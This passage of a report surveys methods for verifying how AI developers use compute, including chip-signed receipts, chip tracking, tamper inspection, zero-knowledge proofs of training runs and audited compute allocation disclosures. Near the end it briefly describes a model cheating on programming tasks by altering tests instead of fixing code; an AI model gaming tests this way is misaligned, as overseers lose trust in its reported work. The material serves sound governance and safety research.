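This is less than a fifth of 10^25, so the developer cannot have trained a model of that size from scratch in the missing hours. The peak rate depends on the type of arithmetic, and a verifier should use the highest that applies. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's peak rate for 8-bit integer calculations at 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. This raises the limit to about 3.6 × 10^24, still well below the threshold.

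A gap that is harmless in one month can become serious over time. If 500,000 chip-hours went missing every month, the developer could perform 1.07 × 10^25 hidden operations in six months and train the model in instalments. It could also add hidden operations to a declared run. If a model had receipts for 9 × 10^24 operations, another 1.8 × 10^24 hidden operations would take it past the European threshold. Baker and colleagues recommend a safety margin for such combinations, such as setting the limits for declared and undeclared work at half the level the agreement is meant to catch.

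Compute accounting would expose one of the lies in the sample declaration, the false training duration. A cluster of 16,384 chips supplies 26.7 million chip-hours in 68 days. If the developer claims that training took 17 days, it accounts for only 6.7 million of those and has to explain the other 20 million. The four-rule signing policy would have let the developer sign the false duration along with a lower total.

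### Accounting without trusted receipts

The calculation is less certain if the chips can't sign reliable receipts. A verifier might count the chips, watch their power meters and confirm by other means that the declared jobs took place. But a developer could claim that a job needed far more chip-hours than it did and use the surplus for a secret run. Baker and colleagues propose crediting each job only with the time it would take on a well-run cluster:

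credited chip-hours = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × U)

Here U is the best utilisation the verifier thinks the job could achieve. Suppose U is 40% and the verifier has confirmed a job of 10^24 operations. An H100 performs at most 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the verifier credits the job with about 700,000 chip-hours. If the developer says it took 2 million, 1.3 million remain unexplained.

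An honest developer with inefficient software would have the same trouble. At 25% utilisation, the job takes 1.1 million chip-hours, and about 400,000 of them look suspicious. The verifier could lower U, but this would give dishonest developers more room to hide work.

Power readings offer another estimate of total compute. If P(t) is the power that the chips draw at time *t* and E(t) is the number of operations they get from each unit of energy, the total is:

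C = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P is easy to measure, but E varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the movement of data in and out of memory. Baker and colleagues conclude that such methods suit agreements where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable. A guarantee processor that counts operations at the source would narrow that margin.

### Finding undeclared chips

Compute accounting covers only the chips the verifier knows about. In the example, if the developer owned 25,000 chips and declared 20,000, its receipts could balance while the other 5,000 trained another model. The sample developer's false declaration of 3,872 chips would go undetected in the same way.

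Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A hidden building may be difficult to find, and there may be no single large one to look for, because developers are learning to spread training over several sites. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, and inspectors can monitor it. They would first locate existing chips through owners' reports and physical counts, then use cameras or security features on the chips to make sure none leave unnoticed.

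New chips are easier to track than old ones. Petrie and colleagues envisage inspectors at every relevant chip factory and an international database of all powerful AI chips. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They acknowledge that chips sold before such a system began would be a challenge, though inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

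Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. A signal cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone with a copy could answer from somewhere else.

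Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill proposed location checks for advanced chips subject to export controls, in order to detect smuggling. These checks would help a verifier find which country a chip is in, but would not produce a signed record of its workload.

Export policy is also an uncertain source of demand for the rest of the technology. Petrie and colleagues hoped American export rules would encourage companies to develop it, citing a January 2025 rule that set security conditions for certain data centres abroad. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

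Other evidence could reveal chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, inspections of suspicious sites, records from companies that supply data centres, financial audits, and reports from employees. They regard satellite images and similar clues as supplements, because a determined state could put a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building. Hiding one would still require builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might talk. Company disclosures could also give investigators more figures to compare.

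A more drastic proposal is to make undeclared chips useless. Chips could stop working, or work only slowly, unless they regularly received a new digital licence. A verifier would not need to find every missing chip, because those without a licence would soon shut down. This would work only for chips with the feature built in, and whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also describe a milder version, in which the chips' owner issues the licences from a small set of chips that the verifier watches.

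### Tampering and inspection

All of these signed records depend on keys that are stored in the developer's own building. Researchers have shown that physical attacks can undermine enclaves in commercial processors.

Defenders of hardware verification reply that a treaty can rely on breakable hardware, provided nobody can break it in large numbers without leaving traces. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what chips have done, and Ansari recommends the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach of relying on inspections to reveal violations. Seals and cameras are cheaper than enclosures that resist every attack, and data centres already have cameras.

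A rough calculation supports this argument. Suppose a developer with 20,000 H100s wants to train a secret model with 10^25 operations over a year, at 40% utilisation. It would have to tamper with about 800 chips, or 4% of the total. If inspectors examined 100 chips at random, the chance that they would miss all the altered ones is:

0.96^100 ≈ 1.7%

If inspectors recognised tampering in only half the altered chips they examined, the chance of detecting none of it would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. A second inspection with a fresh sample would reduce that chance to less than 2%. These figures assume that the inspectors can choose any chip and that the developer cannot swap the altered ones before the inspectors arrive.

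Copying the key from a single chip would not help the developer much either. The developer could use it to sign false records for that chip, but a chip can run for only 720 hours in a 30-day month, and records that claimed more would immediately look wrong. A large secret run would therefore still need false records from hundreds of chips.

Inspections have to be frequent, because inspectors who come once a year may not find broken seals until after the developer has finished training. Inspectors also need access to buildings that states and companies prefer to keep closed. Scher and Thiergart see a trade-off in which countries that allow more physical access can manage with less advanced technology.

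Tamper evidence is not enough if the chips are supposed to enforce a limit on future training, because a government that openly breaks an agreement does not care whether inspectors later find damaged seals. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could remove the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe ways to do this, but they think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, at a cost per chip that they find difficult to estimate.

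## Zero-knowledge proofs of a training run

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, a developer would prove that a run followed a fixed procedure and stayed within a stated amount of compute, while keeping the model, data and code secret. The proof would depend mainly on mathematics, so the auditor would not have to trust the chipmaker or a key inside the AI chips, as chip-signed records require. The developer owns those chips and could tamper with them.

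Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for doing this with frontier models in June 2026. They have measured one of its main overheads, but nobody has built the complete system.

### Earlier proof systems

The first proofs about neural networks were mostly about running finished models. In 2024, ZKML took about an hour to prove that a model with 81 million parameters had produced a given output. zkLLM did the same for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover how each step changes the parameters. In 2023, zkDL handled the training of convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA (2026) proved one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds.

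A frontier run trains a far larger model for far more steps. In their survey of treaty verification, Baker and colleagues reported an estimated 500,000-fold overhead. At that rate, the sample cluster of 16,384 chips would need about 93,000 years to prove its own 68-day run. Baker and colleagues also warned that the developer would have to reveal the model's architecture.

Another obstacle was that most proof systems calculate with exact whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation. Earlier systems converted the model to exact numbers and proved that the converted calculation was done correctly. This may be enough for checking a model's answer, but an auditor of a training run wants to know which calculations the chips performed.

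Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write the chips' rounding rules into the proof and keep the architecture secret. They prove only a random sample of the run, which avoids most of the computation a full proof would need.

### A record that the developer cannot revise

Sampling works only if the developer fixes its account of the whole run before it learns which parts the auditor will check. The design does this in seven stages:

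1. The developer publishes a commitment to the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights (the model's starting parameters). The specification describes every operation in a training step, including the numerical precision and the order of additions. The auditor sees only its hash.
2. The auditor picks a secret random number, the audit seed, and publishes a commitment to it.
3. The auditor names some random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from the initial weights and proves that the step followed the specification.
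4. During training, the chips hash six arrays of intermediate values in every layer. In a model with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, this comes to about 35 gigabytes for a batch of 2,048 tokens. Separate devices hash the messages that travel between servers.
5. The developer publishes the hashes from each step as the next link in a chain.
6. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link, which freezes the record, and then reveals the seed.
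7. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer must prove.

Leaving out a fixed label, each link in the chain is:

a_t = H( a_(t−1) ∥ R_t ∥ n_t ∥ t )

Here *t* is the step number, R_t is the Merkle root of the model's state after that step, and n_t is the hash of the network traffic. Each link contains the previous one, so a change to step 400 would alter all later links, including the one the auditor signed.

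If the developer knew the seed early, it could train as declared in the sampled steps and do something else in the rest. The commitment to the seed also prevents the auditor from choosing a new one after studying the record. The auditor's signature only prevents the developer from changing the record after learning which steps are sampled.

The developer must also keep enough data to prove whichever steps the auditor samples. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes, so saving them after each of a million steps would require 810 petabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest storing only the last 100 steps, which would take 81 terabytes. The auditor would then have to freeze and sample the run in short windows, each with its own seed, before the developer deletes the data. Alternatively, the developer could save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between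 them. A developer that cannot produce the data for a sampled step fails the audit, because if the auditor drew a replacement, the developer could claim to have lost the data for every step it could not prove.

### What an outside measurement adds

As with any commitment, a developer could fill the record with invented numbers. The proofs would expose numbers that do not follow from one another, but they would not show that a consistent record came from a different run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the problem of "phantom computations".

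Suppose the developer wants to train a large model on its 16,384 chips and declare a small one. It could train the small model on a few hundred chips elsewhere, hash every step, and present the result as the work of the main cluster. Each proof would succeed because each step followed the specification, even though the main cluster never performed the computation.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. In a large run, servers must exchange weights and gradients (the numbers that determine how each parameter will change) at every step, and the taps hash these messages. If the auditor asks about a number that crossed the network, the developer must show that the number is in the data behind both the developer's own hash and the tap's. In the example, the taps would have hashed the large model's traffic, which would not match the small model's numbers.

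In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the tap is either a passive device that the auditor owns and installs or a programmable network card in the developer's servers that attests to its own software. The card is easier to introduce but shares the weaknesses of other attested hardware. Either way, the design still depends on some trusted hardware, although a tap is much simpler than an AI chip. The security analysis also assumes that the tap does not collude with the developer.

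Rival states might not agree on who should build the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a tap that contains no processor both sides must trust. It uses passive optical splitters, which duplicate the light in a fibre, and the two sides jointly generate any random numbers they need. Developing a demonstration device should cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

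Matching the traffic to the training record is an unsolved engineering problem. The software that connects the chips splits arrays and partly adds them together before sending them, and its format changes with the settings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest modifying this software or persuading Nvidia to support a documented format. Their taps also cannot capture traffic between chips inside the same server.

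### Proving one step

When the auditor picks a training step, the developer's chips run it again and pass the intermediate values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and proves that the program ran correctly. Here the program is a public checker that compares the values with the hashes in the frozen record and recalculates a random selection of the results.

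Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, in which every number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. Recalculating them all for one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 5.5 × 10^18 arithmetic constraints. The checker instead recalculates 4,605 random entries from each multiplication and fewer from some costlier operations. This reduces the total to about 2.6 × 10^13. If 1% of the entries in a multiplication were false, the chance of missing all of them would be:

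0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20

Freivalds' algorithm checks an entire matrix multiplication more quickly than repeating it. To check that AB = C, it multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. This works in exact arithmetic, but with floating-point numbers the two sides round differently, so the test would reject honestly computed results.

The finished proof is about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop can verify it in milliseconds. A regulator could make the proof the witness for a policy-based key, so that the key could sign a declaration only if the audit had succeeded.

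Producing the proof is much slower. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full step would take seven hours on 1,024 graphics chips and cost about $14,000. If the sample run has a million steps, the cluster performs each one in about six seconds, using 27 chip-hours. Proving a step would take about 7,200 chip-hours, or some 270 times as much. The true ratio could be higher, because the estimate assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens and each step of the sample run processes about 15.6 million.

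### How many steps to check

If a fraction *f* of the steps is false and the auditor checks *k* random steps, the chance of finding at least one false step is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 1% of the steps false and 300 checked:

P = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

| Steps checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
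| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The length of the run hardly matters, so 300 checks provide about the same assurance for 100,000 steps as for a million. Rare cheating is much harder to find. If only one step in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of catching it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call their guarantee "detection-grade" and do not claim cryptographic certainty for the whole run.

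The formula assumes that a check always detects a false step, and such thorough checks are expensive. At $14,000 each, 300 full-step proofs would cost $4.2 million, or about 4% of a $100 million training budget. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a much lower figure, $326,000, for an audit that proves only ten full steps. The audit also includes 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of half a layer's work, and 100 of six consecutive layers.

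If a developer falsified 1% of its training steps, checking ten full steps would catch it with a probability of only about 10%. The 10,000 small checks would almost certainly catch it if those steps were false throughout. But if only one of the 126 layers in each of those steps were false, each random check would have a 0.01/126 chance of hitting a false layer, and the 10,000 checks together would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one. The small checks are therefore good at detecting wholesale invention but weaker against small, targeted changes.

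### Testing a compute ceiling during the run

Before training, the developer can add a promise to its commitment, such as "this run will use no more than 10^25 operations". The record then carries a running total F(t), and each step proof tests two conditions:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step

F(t) ≤ F_max

F_max is the promised ceiling. F_step is the number of operations in one step, which the checker calculates from the secret specification. This adds fewer than 100 constraints to a proof that already has trillions.

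The sample run performs 3.8 × 10^19 operations per step. With a ceiling of 10^25 operations, the total would stay below the limit through step 263,157, on the eighteenth day. The developer could not produce a valid proof for any later step. It could keep training, because the ceiling does not switch off the chips. But if it stopped publishing hashes to hide the extra steps, the taps would detect more exchanges between servers than there were steps in the record.

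A developer could also understate the work in each step or train on undeclared data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways of breaking the ceiling:

| Undeclared change | How the auditor could find it |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | The Merkle tree of the weights has the wrong shape |
| Extra layers | The gradients at the last declared layer do not match the specification |
| Extra data | Sampled inputs are missing from the committed dataset |
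| Extra steps | The taps count more exchanges than the record has steps |

If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, only 1/α of the steps use declared data. The chance that Q random checks expose this is:

P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks have a 99% chance of detecting a training run that used twice the declared data, while detecting 10% more data with the same probability takes 49 checks. Because large violations of a compute limit leave so many traces, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that enforcing a limit could cost only $15,000 to $25,000. They estimate that 500 to 1,000 random full-step proofs would cost $7 million to $14 million.

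The same method could test other promises, such as a limit on the number of steps or on the share of training data that a public filter flags as dangerous. Small amounts of dangerous data are harder to find than a large excess of compute, so a limit on such data would need more checks.

### Which figures are measurements

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their system to slow training by about 2% to 10%. Only part of that range comes from an experiment.

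| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software |
| Total slowdown for a 405-billion-parameter model | About 2–10% | Estimate that applies the small-model measurement to a larger run |
| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips | Estimate from an assumed proving speed |
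| Proofs for the cheaper audit | 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Estimate |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimate |

The 2–10% range is not directly comparable with the earlier overhead of 5 × 10^5. The earlier estimate was for proving a training run, while the new range covers the slowdown of training and excludes the work of generating the sampled proofs. According to the paper, its assumed proving speed may also be too optimistic for floating-point arithmetic.

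The 36 months would end in mid-2029. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare this with six to ten years for custom chips designed for verification. Their schedule requires progress on several of 13 open problems at once. The riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how to change each parameter. Nobody has produced such a proof in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters. The researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol if this turned out to be impossible in practice.

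### Whether repeatable training costs too much

The audit works only if a step gives exactly the same result when the developer runs it again. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the order of additions affects rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Thousands of threads on an AI chip add numbers in whatever order they finish, so the final digits can vary between runs.

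A fixed, or deterministic, order makes some threads wait for others. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' test, this slowed training by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the delay came from backpropagation through attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

A developer could reasonably object to slowing its whole fleet this much. The measured slowdown would add between one and six days to the 68-day sample run. For a company with 200,000 chips in constant use, an 8.2% slowdown is equivalent to losing the work of about 16,400 chips. The slowdown would probably be larger for training on longer sequences.

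The eight-chip test also left out tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single operations across several chips. For the communication this requires, the best deterministic setting Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found loses 64% of the bandwidth. In one passage they estimate that this could make each step 6% to 10% longer, and in another they expect the effect to be small because the chips can calculate while they communicate. If the higher estimate is right, the total slowdown could approach 20%. They propose custom communication software to remove most of the loss but have not tested it.

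Still, a regulator that only wants to verify declared training runs would not need determinism for customer services or small experiments. The measured overhead is also similar to Petrie and Aarne's estimates for encrypting an H100's traffic. The objection is much stronger against an agreement that requires developers to account for everything their chips do.

Recording the order of operations might add less overhead than imposing one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends logging whatever affects rounding: the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, the division of work between chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while a finished model answers requests, so the log can be short. An auditor could then reproduce the rounding on different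 hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters.

That demonstration covered the use of a model, not its training. Cankaya also requires developers to avoid sums whose order depends on which thread finishes first, and the fast version of attention used in training relies on such sums. A log of settings could not reproduce their order, so the developer would probably still have to accept much of the overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured.

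*Verde* (2025) takes another approach, using a software library that fixes the order of floating-point operations across different hardware. It uses the library to settle disputes between companies that run the same machine-learning job and report different results. The paper describes the overhead as practical for compute providers.

### What the design does not cover

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues limit their design to the pre-training of dense models. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router network sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. The specification therefore cannot state in advance which parameters will process which token. The record would have to include the router's choices, and the proof would have to check them.

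The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing answers and receiving scores for them. The model generates its own training material, partly at random, so the developer cannot commit to a full dataset beforehand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would first extend the design to mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers. Until the design covers reinforcement learning, a proof would omit compute that counts towards the threshold in California's law.

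The design also assumes a single data centre where the auditor can observe every link between servers. If a run spans several sites, different companies may control the connections. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think additions to the protocol could close all these gaps without a redesign.

The proofs also don't establish where the initial weights came from. As with a training platform's records, the developer could do most of the training elsewhere and commit to the partly trained weights as its "initial weights". Every proof would succeed, but the running total would omit the earlier compute. A possible remedy is to require developers to generate random initial weights from a public formula, so that the proof could check them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention an extension of this kind but say it is not ready.

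### Re-running the work in a sealed room

A verifier could repeat sampled calculations instead of asking for proofs, which is the approach Cankaya prefers for rival states. Network taps send the verifier hashes of the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers, while the developer keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching data into a small, isolated set of computers in its own building.

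At least three separate clusters in this sealed area would repeat each calculation. The developer, the verifier and a third party would each trust one of them. If the clusters' results matched, a short output would leave the area, such as confirmation that the sampled work followed the rules, and if they differed, only an alarm would.

Each cluster could use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation, even if nobody fully trusts them. A small, secure processor would give the chips the inputs but withhold the answer the developer claimed, so a compromised chip could not copy it. Both sides would only need to inspect simple optical parts, such as the splitters and one-way links that control where data can go.

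Repeating a step takes far less compute than proving it. If the three clusters were as efficient as the sample cluster, repeating 300 steps would take about 24,000 chip-hours, compared with more than 2 million for 300 full-step proofs. The system would also work with existing AI chips. Cankaya wants it to be installable within weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

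This faster approach puts secrets at greater risk because a computer that the verifier built would handle the developer's weights and data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter, so the sealed area would need guards, filtered power lines and shielding against radio signals. With a zero-knowledge proof, none of the verifier's equipment would have to process the unencrypted data. Cankaya would switch to proofs if they required little enough computation.

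Zero-knowledge proofs may already be practical for checking samples of a model's answers. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers broke the rules. However, zkLLM does not reproduce the chips' rounding, and the calculation does not cover training.

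Cankaya's system is also less developed for training than for running finished models. Chips that answer requests can work in groups of a few hundred, with taps only on the links that carry text in and out. Training connects thousands of chips through much faster links. The verifier would have to either tap only the links into and out of the entire cluster, which would miss most of the traffic between servers, or tap the fast links themselves. Cankaya suggests recording random samples of the traffic on the fast links, but engineers are still studying whether they can split the light at such speeds without disrupting the connection.

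Cankaya doubts that verifying a compute total would be enough for a treaty between rivals, because the total reveals little about what a model is or how people use it. The proposed system would let a verifier identify individual calculations and later test them against new rules. Cankaya published the draft partly to invite corrections, and nobody has tested the complete system.

Both designs could lead a regulator to accuse an honest developer by mistake. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies in which faulty hardware silently corrupted a calculation about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the sample run of 26.7 million chip-hours would contain roughly 270 to 2,700 errors. If each error spoiled a different step, and repeating the step always revealed it, an audit of 300 steps would have an 8% to 55% chance of finding at least one. A regulator therefore could not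 treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating, and a developer could disguise small violations as faults. Cankaya recommends that the two sides measure normal error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

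## Audited disclosures of how companies use compute

Proofs and trusted chips are years away from covering everything a large developer's chips do. Audits could start sooner, because they need only good records, access to them and people to read them. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland (2026) argued for these audited reports on 10 November in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, with what he called medium confidence.

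An allocation disclosure covers all of a company's chips over a period and sorts their work by purpose, whereas the sample declaration gives only the total for one model. The group wants allocation disclosures for "pacing", which means delaying when AI systems reach a given level of ability. Lifland argues that almost any pacing rule depends on them, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. For example, if a rule barred companies from using a new model internally for its first few months, an auditor would have to know that none of the company's internal jobs ran that model.

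### From a log entry to a published share

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how a company could produce the figures. It would first log every job in a database, measured in GPU-hours, another name for chip-hours. Each entry gives the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the work:

| Type of work | Who ran it | Other details |
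|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job; any jobs or agents that it started in turn |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript, and the jobs it monitors |

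The log leaves out transcripts that the company has promised its customers not to keep.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the log with invented entries. In one, a user named mchen uses 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips to run train.py on a dataset named web-mix-v9. In another, rlopez uses 12,400 GPU-hours on the same type of chip to run evals.py with rl-envs-v2, whose name suggests a set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

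The company then converts all hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If it counts one GB200 as 2.5 H100s, mchen's job comes to 240,000 H100-hours and rlopez's to 31,000. The choice of ratio can change the published shares. Suppose a company uses 10,000 GB200s for research and 25,000 H100s for customers. Research takes 50% of its compute at a ratio of 2.5, 44% at a ratio of 2, and 29% if the company just counts chips. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their ratios. No neutral standard exists for such choices. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only one openly available set of guidelines for counting compute, and it came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major technology companies.

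Next, AI classifiers and staff decide whether each research job contributes to "capabilities", meaning what the company's models can do. Training a stronger model counts, as do experiments to improve algorithms or data. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, equipment that broke down and new racks not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures for a hypothetical company, one while it develops AI at full speed and one after it has moved compute away from capabilities research.

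| Use of compute | Full speed | Paced |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer work that the company later trains on counts towards capabilities, so the totals for capabilities are 66% and 20%. The 1% in the second column is the difference between that 20% and the 19% for R&D. In a blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to make that period safe.

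The company might publish a disclosure every two weeks. Besides reporting the shares, it would explain its method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, estimate the error rate, and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects.

### What the auditor has to check

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. The first task requires access to the company's systems, while compute accounting and the search for undeclared chips help with the second. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, describes auditors who work like privileged employees and check, among other things, that compute reported as serving customers is used for that purpose.

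Nobody can read every entry in the log. A company with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s uses up to 67 million H100-hours in two weeks, so rlopez's job would be less than 0.05% of the total. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. A company could respond by splitting a large project into small jobs, but the log links each job to the jobs it started, which would help an auditor reconstruct the project.

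The 30 project descriptions give outsiders a check of their own. The company picks the projects at random, and a project that uses more compute is more likely to be picked. Suppose the paced company reports 11% for non-capabilities R&D, but one of those 11 points is really capabilities research. The chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is:

1 − (10/11)^30 ≈ 94%

That is a high chance of including a mislabelled project, but a reader also has to recognise it from the company's short description. If readers recognised only one in five mislabelled projects, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 42%.

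### The 6% error estimate

Dean and Larsen do not think this baseline method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to falsify a disclosure that only informs the public, but once the disclosure is used to enforce a cap, the company benefits from every hour of research it can hide or relabel, and people will look for gaps.

Dean and Larsen's diagram of the method marks seven possible attacks, five between the chips and the database and two at later steps. In one of the later attacks, the company uses outside compute, for example by having another firm generate training data and send it back. In the other, it labels capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen worry about these two in particular because they can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A team whose budget depends on the label "safety", for instance, will tend to describe its work that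 way.

Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That figure is a projection, because the system has only been proposed. It depends on companies accepting the additional measures, and it would mean little if the auditor did not know how many chips the company had. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

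Whether 6% is good enough depends on what the disclosure is for. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities might really be using 21%. An auditor could still tell it apart from a company at 66%. A hidden training run is another matter. For a company with 200,000 H100s, 6% is 12,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform this many operations in a year:

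12,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26

That is above the American states' threshold of 10^26. An audit this accurate could show that a company had moved most of its compute to other uses, but it could not rule out that the company had trained an undeclared model.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a related criticism of aggregate figures in general, arguing that the split between training and other uses reveals little about whether a developer follows more specific rules, and that a verifier needs evidence about individual jobs. Dean and Larsen's auditor would have entries for individual jobs, so the criticism applies mainly to readers who see only the published shares. But the company's own logging software produces those entries, so they are weaker evidence than records from equipment the company does not control.

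The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties that inspectors could check now or soon. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for a treaty are not ready to deploy. Both may be right, because auditors of a cooperative company can rely on its staff and paperwork, while inspectors verifying a treaty between rivals cannot.

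### One job, two labels

The labels are harder to check than the hours. Suppose rlopez's job has a model attempt thousands of programming tasks and records each time it cheats, for example by altering the tests instead of fixing the code. A safety team could use the results to report how often the model cheats, and a training team could use them to reward the model for honest solutions, which would also make it better at programming. The chips, code, data and hours would be identical in both cases, which would differ only in how people use the results, perhaps months after the job ends.

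Dean and Larsen deal with such cases by counting compute towards capabilities if it has *any* positive effect on them, even if the work also improves safety. By that rule, rlopez's job counts as capabilities research as soon as the training team uses the results. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot make large gains in capabilities with compute from the other category.

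A broad definition of capabilities R&D makes relabelling harder to excuse, but taken literally it would leave very little R&D outside that category. The AI Futures Project itself expected in August that most research would mix safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen's description of non-capabilities R&D is looser than their rule because it allows "minimal" effects on capabilities, so someone still has to judge what counts as minimal. The broad definition could also hurt safety research under a 15% cap, because a safety project that an auditor counted as capabilities would compete with the company's next model for the same small share of compute. The company would probably cut the safety project first.

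The August proposals tried to avoid making auditors judge the purpose of research. Companies would devote a minimum share of compute, eventually perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish its code and results, with a few exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Auditors would enforce publication. Companies would have little reason to use this compute for capabilities research, because they would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with competitors. But they might also keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments for fear of giving them away, which would make the research less useful.

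Even so, the AI Futures Project did not expect publication to separate safety research from capabilities research completely. It modelled a company that uses 70% of its compute to serve customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for capabilities research. It assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used for capabilities research. Half of the company's effective capabilities compute would then be labelled as safety research.

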